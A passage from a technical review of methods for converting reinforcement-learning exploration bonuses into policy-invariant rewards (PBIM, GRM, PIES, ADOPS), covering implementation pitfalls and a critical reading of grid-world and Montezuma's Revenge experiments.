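Multiplying all converted rewards by a fixed positive number is also safe. But RND divides its bonuses by a running estimate of their scale. If a program divides after the conversion and the estimate doubles between a bonus and its deduction, the deduction cancels only half the bonus. The totals are then furthest from zero early in training, when the estimate changes fastest. Scaling each bonus before storing it prevents this.

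Some programs normalise the sum of task reward and bonus. Bahrpeyma notes that this can change the balance between them and suggests monitoring the two separately, but treats separate normalisation as an implementation choice that policy invariance does not require. That is correct if the scale is fixed, but if the scale changes during an episode, the bonus and its deduction no longer cancel.

Subtracting an average after the conversion is a mistake too. It changes the reward by the same amount at every step, so the total change depends on episode length, and the agent gains by making episodes longer or shorter. The normalised conversions avoid this by subtracting the average before converting.

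### Discount factors that differ

An agent can safely use different discount factors for the task reward and the bonus. Under the bonus critic's discount factor, the converted rewards from step t onward sum to −C_t whatever the agent does, so they cannot make one action better than another, even if the task critic has a higher discount factor.

The guarantee fails if the conversion uses the wrong one of the two factors. Suppose the conversion uses γ but the bonus critic uses δ. A bonus of b with a deduction k steps later is then worth

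b · [1 − (δ/γ)^k]

at the time of the bonus, when it should be worth nothing. For factors of 0.99 and 0.999, the agent keeps or loses these shares of each bonus:

| Steps until deduction | Conversion 0.999, critic 0.99 | Conversion 0.99, critic 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps 0.9% | loses 0.9% |
| 10 | keeps 8.7% | loses 9.5% |
| 100 | keeps 60% | loses 147% |

In the first case, the total is positive and the agent still has an incentive to fixate on the bonus. In the second, the total is negative and the agent learns to avoid novelty, which a designer could easily mistake for a sign that the bonus is too weak. The total moves further from zero as the delay grows. If the check used the conversion's discount factor instead of the critic's, the total would be zero in both cases.

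### Where the episode ends

In the original RND setup, the bonus return continues from one game into the next, so the bonus critic's training target at the end of a game is the last reward plus the discounted value of the next game's first state. This does not harm a correct conversion if the critic is accurate, because the next game's converted rewards also add up to zero and its first state therefore has a value of zero.

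A critic that has learned to predict the bonuses but not yet the deductions will give the starting state a positive value, so the agent appears to gain by ending the game and starting another. The designer can detect this by logging the bonus critic's estimate for starting states, which should approach zero for every policy. Stopping the bonus return at the end of each game removes the problem.

The worse mistake is to end the return when the game ends but carry the deductions over into the next game. An agent can then keep a bonus by ending the game within D steps of receiving it. The return and the deductions must either both stop at the end of a game or both continue into the next.

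Time limits need similar care. Many learners treat a time limit as an interruption, so they add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. Gymnasium, the software interface that Forbes and colleagues used for Montezuma's Revenge, flags a real ending as "terminated" and a time limit as "truncated". If the conversion checks only "terminated", it never deducts the bonuses of an agent that runs out of time.

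DoorKey episodes can last 640 steps. With γ = 0.995 and a steady bonus of 0.01 per step, an agent that continued until the time limit would collect a discounted bonus total of 1.92, more than the task reward of 1. The totals would be zero in episodes that reach the goal and positive in those that time out, so the designer should log the two groups separately.

The opposite error is to deduct the bonuses at the time limit and then add the bonus critic's estimate for the last state. That estimate already includes the expected deductions, so they are counted roughly twice. With two critics, the task critic can estimate rewards beyond the time limit, while the bonus critic assigns a value of zero to everything after it. With a single critic, the simplest safe choice is to treat the time limit as a real ending for both rewards.

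### Replayed experience

Some algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. The bonuses in the buffer go out of date as the RND predictor learns, so a program may recompute them with the latest network. If it does not recompute the deductions as well, they no longer match the bonuses.

With a delay of one step and γ = 0.99, a state that once earned a bonus of 0.5 led to a deduction of 0.505 on the next step. If the bonus is recomputed as 0.1 but the deduction stays the same, the two together are worth 0.1 − 0.99 × 0.505 ≈ −0.4, so the agent learns to avoid states because they used to be new. The zero-total check reveals this fault when run on episodes in the buffer, because their totals fall further below zero as the episodes age.

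Recomputing both parts is easiest with D = 1. If the bonus is the RND error of the state the agent enters, an ordinary stored step contains both states the program needs. Each stored step must also show whether it is the first or last of its episode, because those steps follow different rules. With D = 10 the program also needs the observation from ten steps earlier, and with PBIM the final reward depends on every earlier bonus, so the buffer has to hold whole episodes.

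Bahrpeyma distinguishes a consistent reward from a stable one. Storing the rewards as the agent received them keeps each bonus matched with its deduction, but the critic then learns from random samples that mix rewards from many versions of the bonus network. Recomputing all the rewards makes them consistent with each other, but they change at the next recomputation. If the learner adds up rewards over several steps, those rewards must come from compatible versions of the network.

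As a compromise, Bahrpeyma suggests updating the potential only at set intervals and clearing or reweighting the buffer each time, which loses some stored experience. The review found no controlled study comparing these options. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trained the DoorKey and Montezuma's Revenge agents, avoids the mismatch because it trains only on recent experience, but its critic still has to adjust to a changing bonus.

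### The hidden debt

Even when a program passes every check, its values can be hard for the critic to learn. The amount still to be deducted depends on what the agent has collected so far, but the critic usually receives only the current state as input.

Suppose the agent in the Doom map earns a bonus of 0.01 per step, with PBIM and γ = 0.99. Its outstanding balance is 1.73 if it enters a room after 100 steps, and 6.46 if it enters after 200. When both cases are equally common, the critic's best estimate is minus the average balance, or −4.1, which is off by about 2.4 each time. The vest is worth only 1, so errors of this size can easily hide it.

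The errors can also make the wrong action look better. Critics usually learn by bootstrapping, so the target for one state includes the critic's own estimate for the next. Suppose the left corridor leads to a room the agent usually enters with a balance of 1.73, and the right corridor leads to one it usually enters with 6.46. The critic will rate going left about 4.7 higher, even though an agent at the junction has the same balance whichever way it goes.

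PBIM's theorem still holds here, since no policy gains or loses bonus over a whole episode. But the theorem compares actions after the same history, while the critic averages over different histories, which introduces bias. Training on complete returns, without bootstrapping, would remove this bias but not the noise.

One remedy is to give the critic the outstanding balance C as an extra input. No other information about the history is necessary, because the remaining converted rewards are always worth −C. But this could also remove the benefit of the bonus. After a step with converted reward F, the new balance is C′ = (C + F)/γ, and a critic that has learned the rule finds that

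F + γ·(−C′) − (−C) = F − (C + F) + C = 0.

Every step then matches the critic's prediction exactly, so the bonus no longer affects what the agent learns. A network can learn such a simple rule quickly, possibly long before the agent finds the task reward.

A 2003 result by Wiewiora, recounted by Bahrpeyma, helps to explain why. For a Q-learning agent with a table of values and any of the usual ways of choosing actions, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect on behaviour as starting the table at the potential. If the table had an entry for every combination of state and balance, a conversion would make the agent initially optimistic about histories with many bonuses. That optimism fades as the agent learns about the deductions, which are easier to learn when it can see the balance.

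Forbes and colleagues report no tests of this input. Their DoorKey agents had a memory layer because they saw only part of the grid, and the layer may also have helped the critic estimate the balance. A designer could add the input late in training, once the agent reaches the goal reliably, but that is also untested. Normalisation reduces the problem by keeping the balance smaller. A one-step delay nearly removes it for RND, since the balance is then just the novelty of the current state divided by γ.

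### Testing the trained agent

A test of the conversion needs at least three groups of agents: one with no bonus, one with the raw bonus and one with the converted bonus. The first shows whether the bonus helps, and the second shows what the conversion changes. The designer should put as much effort into tuning the raw bonus coefficient as into choosing the delay and normalisation, or any difference may only reflect better tuning. These requirements resemble the reporting standard that Bahrpeyma proposes but has not applied to published work. That standard also calls for a deliberately misleading signal, which for an exploration bonus could be a source of novelty far from the goal.

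The main measure should be the task reward alone, recorded throughout training with exploration switched off. Forbes and colleagues, for example, trained agents in cliff walking, a grid world where the shortest route runs along a cliff edge. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for falling off and −1 for every other move. By the end of training, the agents still chose a random move 10% of the time. An agent that does this while following the shortest route falls in more than a fifth of its episodes, so a longer route away from the edge gets a better training score. Forbes and colleagues therefore tested the final policies without random moves.

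Learning speed and final quality need separate measures. In DoorKey, Forbes and colleagues counted an agent as converged when its average episode length first fell below its own final average. By this measure, one agent with a converted bonus converged later than an agent with the raw bonus. It had started reaching the goal consistently before the other agent did, but then took longer to shorten its route. Forbes and colleagues kept the measure because they had chosen it before running the experiments.

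To measure fixation, the designer should define the bonus sources in advance and count the steps agents spend on them. In the television maze, these would be the steps on which the agent changes the channel. In DoorKey, they would include turning on the spot without then moving in the new direction. With a learned bonus, the designer can save the states that earned the largest bonuses late in the raw-bonus runs and count how often each group visits them. The best route may pass through some of these states anyway, so the baseline is the count for a policy known to do the task.

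The conversion is working if the converted group earns at least as much task reward as the raw group and spends less time at the bonus sources. If the raw bonus helps on a task but the converted group does no better than the group without a bonus, the agents have probably learned about the deductions too early. If they still linger at the sources even though the totals are zero, they may need more training, or the critic may be failing to distinguish between different balances.

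Each group needs several training runs with different random seeds. The shaded bands in the DoorKey plots show the spread among 16 parallel processes, which normally supply data to a single network. The grid changes with each episode, so the bands reflect differences between episodes and are little help in estimating how much a second training run would differ. For cliff walking, Forbes and colleagues trained ten agents with each method. If the designer tries several delays, they should use new seeds for the final comparison, because the best of several single runs may have been lucky.

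## What the grid-world experiments show

Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM and GRM in DoorKey and in short and long versions of cliff walking. In all three grids, the best policy is to reach a goal in as few steps as possible, so extra steps show how far the bonus distracts an agent. In DoorKey, agents with the unconverted bonus stalled, and most of the conversions prevented this. In cliff walking, agents could learn without any bonus, so those tests are better evidence that the conversions protect agents from distraction than that they help agents explore.

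### The DoorKey experiment

The grid measures 8 by 8 tiles, and each episode has a new layout. An episode ends at the goal or after 640 steps. The count bonus α/n uses separate counts for each tile with and without the key, so every tile becomes new again once the agent picks up the key. The program takes the counts from its own record of the game. Forbes and colleagues chose this to show that a conversion can handle a bonus based on information the agent cannot see.

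Forbes and colleagues trained the agents with PPO and the recurrent memory layer mentioned earlier, for a total of 10 million steps across 16 copies of the game. They compared eight reward schemes: no bonus, the raw bonus, and three conversions (PBIM, GRM with D = 1 and GRM with D = 10), with each conversion run both with and without normalisation. They picked three settings of α and γ in which the bonus should change the best action rarely, sometimes and often, respectively.

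The table shows the average number of steps per episode at the end of training and, in brackets, the number of training steps (in millions) until the agent converged. An agent failed to converge if it ran out of time in any episode during its last 1,000 measurements.

| Reward scheme | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 (2.95) | 634.8 (failed) | 634.8 (failed) |
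| Raw bonus | 37.3 (1.46) | 60.5 (2.88) | 62.0 (6.07) |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 (1.67) | 51.8 (1.67) | 51.2 (1.26) |
| PBIM, unnormalised | 37.1 (2.29) | 635.9 (failed) | 634.7 (failed) |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 36.8 (1.85) | 37.1 (1.50) | 38.0 (1.19) |
| GRM, D = 10, unnormalised | 37.4 (1.01) | 37.6 (1.17) | 37.6 (1.18) |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 36.9 (over 2.95) | 36.3 (2.62) | 37.5 (1.67) |
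| GRM, D = 1, unnormalised | 36.2 (5.39) | 634.5 (failed) | 35.7 (5.86) |

With α = 0.02, the agent with the raw bonus learned to reach the goal but took 60.5 steps. Normalised PBIM cut this to 51.8, and three of the four GRM agents needed only 36 to 38. The agents with no bonus, unnormalised PBIM and unnormalised D = 1 failed to learn the task. Their averages were just below the 640-step limit, so they reached the goal only occasionally.

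The strongest bonus, α = 0.025, also slowed learning. The agent with the raw bonus took 6.07 million steps to converge, compared with about 1.2 million for both agents with D = 10. These figures understate the difference because each agent's target was its own final average. The agent with the raw bonus only had to get down to 62 steps, while the others had to get down to 38.

The results were quite different with α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, where an agent gains nothing by stalling on a new tile. The eight agents' final episodes differed in length by at most 1.5 steps, and the agent with no bonus had the shortest. The raw bonus halved the time to convergence and added only 1.4 steps to the final episodes. Of the conversions, only unnormalised D = 10 learned faster than the raw bonus. Normalised PBIM, normalised D = 10 and unnormalised PBIM learned more slowly than the raw bonus but faster than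 no bonus. Unnormalised D = 1 took 5.39 million steps, which was longer than with no bonus, and Forbes and colleagues say the same of the normalised version.

Forbes and colleagues suggest that agents in this easier setting learned about the deductions before they had solved the task, so they stopped pursuing the bonus too early. Conversion therefore has a drawback when the raw bonus does little harm.

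The normalised versions of PBIM and GRM consistently produced better final policies than the raw bonus. The longer paper claims this for both methods in general, but without normalisation PBIM failed in two settings and D = 1 failed in one. D = 10 without normalisation ended at 37.4 steps in the easiest setting, no better than the raw bonus at 37.3.

It is also unclear which task reward the agents trained on. Forbes and colleagues describe it as 1 for reaching the goal at any time. The Farama Foundation, which publishes DoorKey, documents the standard reward as 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit), which gives 0.95 for reaching the goal in 36 steps and 0.92 in 60. If the agents trained on the standard reward, each step of waiting reduced the task return by up to 0.0014 more than the earlier calculation assumed. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, waiting once on a new tile would then reduce the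 task return by at most 0.0064 and still earn a bonus of 0.01, so the raw bonus would encourage stalling under either reward.

### One training run per result

The DoorKey results appear to come from a single training run for each scheme and setting. Forbes and colleagues report no repeated runs, and the spread they show is only across the 16 parallel processes.

Their significance tests don't solve this problem. In the first PBIM paper, Forbes and colleagues compared the raw bonus with normalised PBIM at α = 0.02 and obtained a t-statistic of 27.4 for a difference of 8.7 steps, which implies a standard error of about 0.3 steps. Episode lengths had standard deviations of 22 to 28 steps, so an error that small requires more than 10,000 measurements per agent. The test therefore compares many episodes played by two trained networks. It is strong evidence that these two networks behave differently,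 but not that two newly trained networks would differ in the same way.

Some results suggest that chance in training matters. Unnormalised D = 1 failed at α = 0.02 but produced the shortest episodes in the table, 35.7 steps, at α = 0.025. Forbes and colleagues attribute this to the stronger signal from a larger bonus. But raising α by a quarter raises both the bonus and the penalty for staying in a novel area by a quarter. The balance between them does not change, so a lucky run is at least as plausible an explanation.

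The evidence that DoorKey requires a bonus is also weak. α has no effect without a bonus, and the two no-bonus results at γ = 0.995 are identical, so they probably come from the same run. The agent in that run failed, but another agent without a bonus solved the same task at γ = 0.99. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the higher discount factor makes the task harder to learn. A higher discount factor weakens the incentive to hurry, but it cannot make the goal harder to find the first time, because the agent has no rewards to discount until then. Several runs at each discount factor would be needed to measure how often an agent without a bonus fails.

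The evidence that the raw bonus causes stalling is stronger. Stalling appeared in both settings where the stalling inequality predicted it, with averages of 60.5 and 62.0 steps. The seven GRM runs that converged in those settings all ended between 35.7 and 38.0 steps. Chance alone is unlikely to separate the two groups so cleanly.

### Why PBIM agents kept taking 50 steps

PBIM leaves the optimal policies unchanged, yet the agents with normalised PBIM ended up taking about 14 more steps than those with D = 10. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find an optimal policy, so this result doesn't contradict it. However, the theorem alone is a poor guide to how much time a trained agent will waste.

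In the first paper, Forbes and colleagues attributed the longer episodes to the higher discount factor. Their later GRM results weaken that explanation, because agents with the same discount factor reached 36 to 38 steps. In the longer paper, they suggest that PBIM's late deduction may mislead agents so much that they don't reach the optimal policy in a reasonable time.

The convergence times make it doubtful that the agents needed more training. At α = 0.02, the agent with normalised PBIM first got below 51.8 steps after 1.67 million training steps, and its average was still 51.8 at the end of the 10 million, so it had made no lasting progress in more than 8 million steps.

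A lasting error in the critic would explain this better. As described in the previous section, the critic may be unable to estimate how much bonus is still to be deducted, and further training does not remove the resulting bias. The recurrent layer may not have tracked that amount accurately enough to prevent this. The incentive to improve was also weak, since at γ = 0.995, cutting an episode from 51.8 to 37.1 steps raises the discounted value of the goal only from 0.77 to 0.83. A small error in predicting the deductions could hide that gain. Forbes and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require measuring the critic's errors for agents that reach the same place with different amounts of bonus still to be deducted.

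The DoorKey results don't include the length of the shortest possible route, averaged over layouts. The best result from any agent was about 36 steps, and the true optimum may be lower. The results can therefore show that one agent wastes fewer steps than another, but not that any agent became optimal.

### Distraction on the short cliff

In cliff walking, the agent starts in the bottom left corner of the grid and must reach the bottom right corner. All the tiles between them on the bottom row are cliff. The optimal route is the shortest one, which takes 13 steps (one up, eleven across and one down) and earns a total reward of 88.

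Forbes and colleagues used tabular Q-learning, which stores a Q-value for each tile and action instead of training a network to estimate Q-values. The bonus came from RND. They trained ten agents with each reward scheme, so these results, unlike those from DoorKey, show how much training runs vary.

On such a small grid, the RND bonus would soon have faded and preserved the optimal policy without any conversion. To keep the bonus from fading, Forbes and colleagues set the predictor's learning rate to one millionth and multiplied its error by 1,000.

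This tests the conversions against a persistent distraction, but it makes RND a poor measure of novelty. If the predictor hardly learns, its error on a tile depends mainly on the two networks' random starting weights and very little on how often the agent has visited it. The bonus is then close to a fixed set of arbitrary rewards across the grid. Forbes and colleagues acknowledge that they intentionally chose a "bad" bonus for this environment.

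Agents in the first paper trained for 4,000 episodes under one of four schemes: no bonus, raw RND, PBIM with normalisation, or PBIM without it. Agents with raw RND or unnormalised PBIM did not learn to reach the goal. Agents with normalised PBIM earned as much reward as those with no bonus and followed the shortest route along the cliff.

The longer paper covers all eight schemes and 5,000 episodes. Agents with no bonus again learned fastest, finding the optimal policy in around 500 episodes, and agents with any of the three normalised conversions were about as quick. Agents with raw RND took around 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards. Unnormalised PBIM and unnormalised D = 10 also slowed learning, though much less than raw RND did, and unnormalised D = 1 slowed it only slightly.

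The raw bonus prevented learning in the first study but only delayed it in the second. The second study ran for 1,000 more episodes, and its agents' share of random moves fell to 10% after 180 episodes, compared with 2,250 in the first. Either difference could explain the different result. In both studies, normalised PBIM removed most or all of the delay.

In the stricter final tests, which had no random moves, only the agents with no bonus and the two groups with D = 1 consistently reached the goal in 13 steps. The other groups took longer on average, and unnormalised D = 10 took the longest. For normalised PBIM and normalised D = 10, the most common action on each tile still followed the shortest route, so only a minority of the ten agents strayed from it.

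### The long cliff

Forbes and colleagues then widened the grid to 50 columns, expecting agents to need a bonus to find the distant goal. They allowed 10,000 episodes of up to 100 steps. The longer paper gives the best possible result as a reward of 49 in 52 steps. But one step up, 49 across and one down make 51 steps, for a reward of 50, so the printed figures appear to be off by one.

The first study found some evidence that exploration bonuses help. After 3,000 episodes, agents with raw RND and normalised PBIM earned more on average than agents with no bonus, although the difference was statistically significant only for PBIM. None of the three groups settled on a stable route. Agents with raw RND never got beyond the 42nd column. Those with PBIM had found the goal, but the higher Q-values had not yet spread back along the route to it.

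The second study did not confirm the benefit. This time the agents with no bonus learned the task, and they tied with normalised PBIM, normalised D = 10 and both versions of D = 1 for the best final score, about 48. The remaining groups, including raw RND, needed at most one more step on average. The raw bonus did almost no harm, so a conversion had little harm to prevent.

Agents with D = 1 earned the highest reward during training, ahead of those with no bonus. But random moves distort training rewards even more here than on the short grid, because an agent that follows the cliff edge falls off in about 70% of its episodes. This favours longer routes.

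The two papers report the same settings for the long grid, including the number of episodes, the discount factor, the schedule for random moves and the changes to RND. Yet agents with no bonus failed in one study and came close to the optimum in the other. Forbes and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Neither paper gives the Q-learning agents' learning rate, so it could have differed between the studies. Until someone finds the cause, the apparent benefit in the first study is weak evidence that PBIM helps agents explore.

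### How much depends on normalisation and the delay

Normalisation mattered most for PBIM. Without it, agents failed in two of the three DoorKey settings and in the first study of the short cliff, probably because the deduction on the last step can exceed the task reward. Suppose an untrained DoorKey agent reaches the goal after 100 steps, having visited 25 tiles four times each, with the bonuses spread evenly over the episode. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, unnormalised PBIM deducts about 1.3 on the last step. The task reward is 1, so reaching the goal brings a net loss of about 0.3. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the deduction is only about 0.4, so reaching the goal still brings a net gain. This matches the results, since unnormalised PBIM failed with the larger bonus and succeeded with the smaller one.

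A delay of ten steps avoids the problem in DoorKey. The final deduction then covers only ten bonuses, or about 0.1 in the α = 0.02 example, which leaves most of the goal's reward intact. That probably explains why normalisation made little difference to the final policies with D = 10. The unnormalised version converged slightly or substantially faster in all three settings.

On the short cliff, however, unnormalised D = 10 produced the worst final policies of any conversion. The best route there has only 13 steps, so a delay of ten leaves ten of the twelve bonuses to be deducted on the last step, which makes the conversion almost the same as PBIM. In a 37-step DoorKey episode, the same delay deducts most of the bonuses before the agent reaches the goal. The effect of a delay therefore depends on the length of the route, and a designer has to check that length before reusing a value that worked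 on another task.

With D = 1, normalisation helped in some settings but not in others. It turned failure into success at α = 0.02 and sped up learning at α = 0.025, but Forbes and colleagues report that it slowed learning at γ = 0.99. They attribute this to the two opposing biases described earlier. Without normalisation the agent loses reward for staying in novel areas, while with it the agent can gain a little by staying in familiar ones. This explanation is reasonable, but it was proposed after the results were seen, and each case was run only once.

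Normalised D = 10 has the best overall record. It ended at 37 or 38 steps in every DoorKey setting, converged in under 2 million steps each time, and learned the short cliff about as fast as an agent with no bonus. It is therefore a sensible first choice for tasks of a similar length. This recommendation is untested, because Forbes and colleagues tried only delays of one step, ten steps and the whole episode, and compared them on the same runs that led them to favour ten.

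The case for normalisation may also depend on all three grids rewarding speed. Without normalisation, agents tend at first to delay the end of the episode, when the deduction is applied, which is counterproductive when the goal is to finish quickly. Forbes and colleagues (2025) suggest that this tendency does less harm in tasks where longer episodes usually bring more task reward, so normalisation may be less useful there.

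They also note that in every environment where PBIM had sped up learning, episodes lasted at most 640 steps (the DoorKey limit) and the discount factor was between 0.99 and 0.995. Over 640 steps, the deduction for a bonus received on the first step grows to about 25 times that bonus at γ = 0.995 and about 600 times at γ = 0.99.

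## Long episodes: the Montezuma's Revenge tests and ADOPS

In the grid worlds, episodes were short and agents could often solve the task without a bonus. Montezuma's Revenge is harder because a game can last 4,500 steps and the rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. In 2025, Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM, GRM and PIES on this game, and none did better than the unconverted RND bonus. They then proposed Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), which alters a bonus only where the bonus would change how actions rank for the task.

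### How deductions grow

In PBIM and GRM, deductions grow exponentially with the delay, so the growth is barely noticeable over ten steps and enormous over thousands. The table shows how many times larger than the bonus the deduction is:

| Steps until deduction | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.005 | 1.001 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
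| 640 (DoorKey limit) | 620 | 25 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 150 | 2.7 |
| 4,500 (long game of Montezuma's Revenge) | 4 × 10^19 | 6 × 10^9 | 90 |

With the bonus critic's γ of 0.99, if the agent receives a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 4,500-step game, PBIM deducts about 4 × 10^19 on the last step. Discounted to the first step, that deduction is exactly 1, as the theorem requires. But the critic also has to estimate the value of states near the end of the game, where the deduction is barely discounted.

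Normalisation doesn't solve the problem, because the program subtracts an average and individual bonuses differ from it. If the first bonus is only 0.001 above the average, the final deduction for it is 4 × 10^16. If the early bonuses are below the average, the final reward can be positive and equally large.

32-bit floating-point numbers cannot represent the deduction accurately. They keep about seven significant digits, and the deduction for a bonus on step 1,700 is 26 million times smaller than the deduction for an equal bonus on step 0. When the program adds the two, the smaller one is lost to rounding, so the agent's actions late in the game no longer affect the deduction in the way the proof assumes.

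A discount factor of 0.999 would reduce the largest multiplier to 90. But PBIM would still deduct thousands of bonuses on a single step, and changing the discount factor also changes how far ahead the agent looks for novelty.

### Agents that stopped learning

Neither version of PBIM earned any task reward in Montezuma's Revenge. Forbes and colleagues found that the huge final rewards had saturated the agent's action probabilities.

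The agent's policy network gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If two scores differ by 20, the lower-scoring action is about two billionths as likely as the other. An enormous reward can produce an update that pushes the scores this far apart. The agent then takes the same action practically every time, and further training hardly changes the probabilities, so it stays stuck even if later rewards are small.

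Forbes and colleagues trained only one agent with each version of PBIM, which is too few to estimate an average score. But the deductions grow because of the formula, and this would affect any long episode with the same discount factor.

### Shorter delays also fell behind

GRM can avoid the explosion by deducting each bonus after a fixed delay of D steps. In the tests by Forbes and colleagues, agents with GRM did better than those with PBIM but earned less task reward than those with plain RND. The comparison with RND used ten runs for each version of GRM and 20 for RND. If the methods were equally good, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed (the p-value) would be 0.009 with normalisation and 0.031 without.

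Exponential growth can't explain this if the delay is short, because at D = 1 a deduction is only 1.01 times the bonus. The bonus may instead have stopped guiding the agent too early. In DoorKey, a delay of ten steps covered more than a quarter of a 37-step route. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent may have to explore for hundreds of steps before it finds any task reward, and a critic can learn about a deduction that comes one step after the bonus long before then.

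A longer delay would postpone this discovery but enlarge the deductions. At γ = 0.99, a deduction is 20 times the bonus after 300 steps and 152 times after 500. There may therefore be no delay that is both long enough to guide the agent and short enough for the critic to learn from. Confirming this explanation would require recording when the critic learns to predict the deductions and how far the agent has explored by then.

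The baseline for the earlier conversions was RND with its bonus intact, although Bahrpeyma describes them as failing to outperform "unshaped exploration". The result shows that agents lost some of the benefit of RND when the bonus was converted, not that they would have done as well with no bonus. Agents without any bonus did score points in the original RND study, so a no-bonus group would have been a useful comparison.

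### Removing the bonus during training

PIES makes no deductions. In the Montezuma's Revenge test, the weight ξ of the added reward fell from 1 to 0 over the first half of training. With a linear schedule, as in the original method, an agent a quarter of the way through training would receive half of each bonus.

PIES agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as training neared the halfway point and never recovered. Forbes and colleagues conclude that PIES can benefit from the bonus or preserve the optimal policies, but not both at once. The guarantee takes effect only when the bonus's weight reaches zero, and by then the agent is learning from the task reward alone.

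This had been less of a problem in the tasks for which Behboudian and colleagues designed PIES. Besides the 2-by-2 grid, they tested it with good advice in a 20-by-20 grid and a pole-balancing task. It sped up learning in both, and worked best when the advice faded over 100 episodes in the grid and 200 in pole balancing. But agents could learn these tasks even without advice, so they could manage once it had gone.

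It is less obvious why agents in Montezuma's Revenge lose skills they already had. One possible reason is that the task reward gives little feedback on the hundreds of steps between rewards. The bonus may have reinforced useful behaviour on those steps, and small errors in the task critic could undo that behaviour once the bonus was gone.

The test covers only one schedule. A slower one might have delayed or prevented the decline, but it would also have delayed the guarantee. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises fixed schedules because they can waste training on bad advice and remove good advice too early. EIPO avoids a fixed schedule but lacks the guarantee.

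### A cap and a floor

ADOPS allows an added reward to increase the value of some actions more than others, as long as the best actions for the task remain the best and all other actions remain worse. The added reward therefore doesn't need to cancel out.

To check this, the program needs separate estimates for the task (extrinsic) and bonus (intrinsic) rewards. Let V_E and V_I be the expected task and bonus returns from the current state, Q_E the expected task return after a particular action, and V_I′ the expected bonus return from the next state.

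If the action earns a bonus of B, its total value is Q_E + B + γV_I′. The state's total value is V_E + V_I. The two are equal when B equals

L = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I′.

ADOPS uses L as a limit, and the direction of the limit depends on whether the action is worse for the task:

If Q_E < V_E, the agent receives min(B, L − ε).

If Q_E ≥ V_E, the agent receives max(B, L).

Here ε is an arbitrarily small positive number. The rule caps the bonus for an action that is worse for the task, so that the action's total value stays below the state's. If an action is at least as good for the task, the rule instead sets a floor on the bonus to keep the action's total value from falling below the state's. Forbes and colleagues write the rule as a correction added to the original bonus, which gives the same result.

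Suppose V_E is 10, Q_E is 9, V_I is 2 and γV_I′ is 2.5. The action costs 1 in task return but leads to a more novel state. The limit is

L = 10 − 9 + 2 − 2.5 = 0.5.

A bonus of 1 would give the action a total value of 12.5, more than the state's value of 12, so ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.5. A bonus of 0.4 would give a total of 11.9, which is already below 12, so ADOPS leaves that bonus unchanged.

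Now suppose another action in the same state has Q_E = 10, so taking it loses no task return, but it leads somewhere familiar where γV_I′ is only 1.2. The limit is 0.8. If the action earns a bonus of 0.3, ADOPS raises it to 0.8 so that the action isn't penalized for its lack of novelty.

The cap gives the same threshold as the earlier stalling test. An agent that waits one step has the same prospects one step later, so Q_E = γV_E and V_I′ is about equal to V_I. The cap becomes (1 − γ)(V_E + V_I), or (1 − γ)·W in the earlier notation. In the DoorKey example with γ = 0.995 and the goal 40 steps away, W is at most 1.55, so ADOPS would cut the waiting bonus from 0.01 to just under 0.0078.

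### The ideal version and the practical one

In the ideal version, V_E and Q_E are the values under optimal play for the task. V_I is the largest bonus return the agent can collect while still playing optimally for the task.

The cap keeps the total value of every action that is worse for the task at least ε below V_E + V_I. The floor raises the total value of every optimal action to at least V_E + V_I, and none can exceed this because V_I is already the largest bonus return an optimal policy can collect. The actions with the highest total value are therefore exactly the optimal ones.

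But this version requires the optimal values, which are what the agent is trying to learn. The practical version uses estimates for the agent's current policy instead. Agents with RND often have two critics already, so ADOPS needs no additional networks. If the critics estimate only the values of states, a program can apply the rule at each step as follows:

```
Q_E   = R + γ_E · V_E(next state)
limit = V_E(state) − Q_E + V_I(state) − γ_I · V_I(next state)

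if Q_E < V_E(state):
    F = min(B, limit − ε)
else:
    F = max(B, limit)
```

The task critic uses the discount factor γ_E, and the bonus critic uses γ_I. If the episode ends at this step, the values of the next state are zero.

The practical version compares an action with the average under the current policy, so it doesn't guarantee that the best action stays ranked first at every stage of training. Suppose three actions have task values of 10, 9 and 2, and the agent picks each equally often. The average is 7, so the bonus for the action worth 9 has no cap, and a large enough bonus can make that action look better than the one worth 10.

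Suppose the agent then settles on the action worth 9. V_E becomes 9, and the action worth 10 is better than the average. The floor ensures that that action's total value is at least that of the current policy, but if the two are equal, the agent has no incentive to switch.

The guarantee therefore assumes that training ends only in stable policies. The settled policy in this example is unstable. If the agent takes the action worth 10 in 1% of cases, V_E rises to 9.01 and the action worth 9 falls below the average. The cap then makes the action worth 9 look worse than the action worth 10, and training moves the policy further towards the better action. A small departure from an optimal policy instead introduces actions that are worse for the task, and the cap gives the agent an incentive to return.

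If the critics are accurate, this argument rules out any stable policy that is suboptimal for the task. But the cap guarantees a difference of only ε, which may be much smaller than the critics' errors, so a real agent could remain near an unstable policy for a long time.

ADOPS does not require episodes to end or the bonus to be future-agnostic, so it could handle an empowerment bonus, which PBIM cannot. But its guarantee depends on what the critics learn, whereas the zero total in PBIM and GRM follows from the rewards alone.

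### Why ADOPS is not potential-based

Forbes and colleagues use a simple example to show that ADOPS allows bonuses that are not potential-based. If the bonus equals the task reward, every return doubles, so the ranking of policies cannot change.

At the junction in the Doom map, going left is worth 0.37 and going right 0.30. The bonus adds another 0.37 for going left and 0.30 for going right, so left is still better. A potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies would have to add the same expected amount whichever way the agent goes. This bonus adds different amounts, so it doesn't have that form. GRM would eventually deduct all of the bonus, while ADOPS would leave it unchanged because the bonus already favours the better action.

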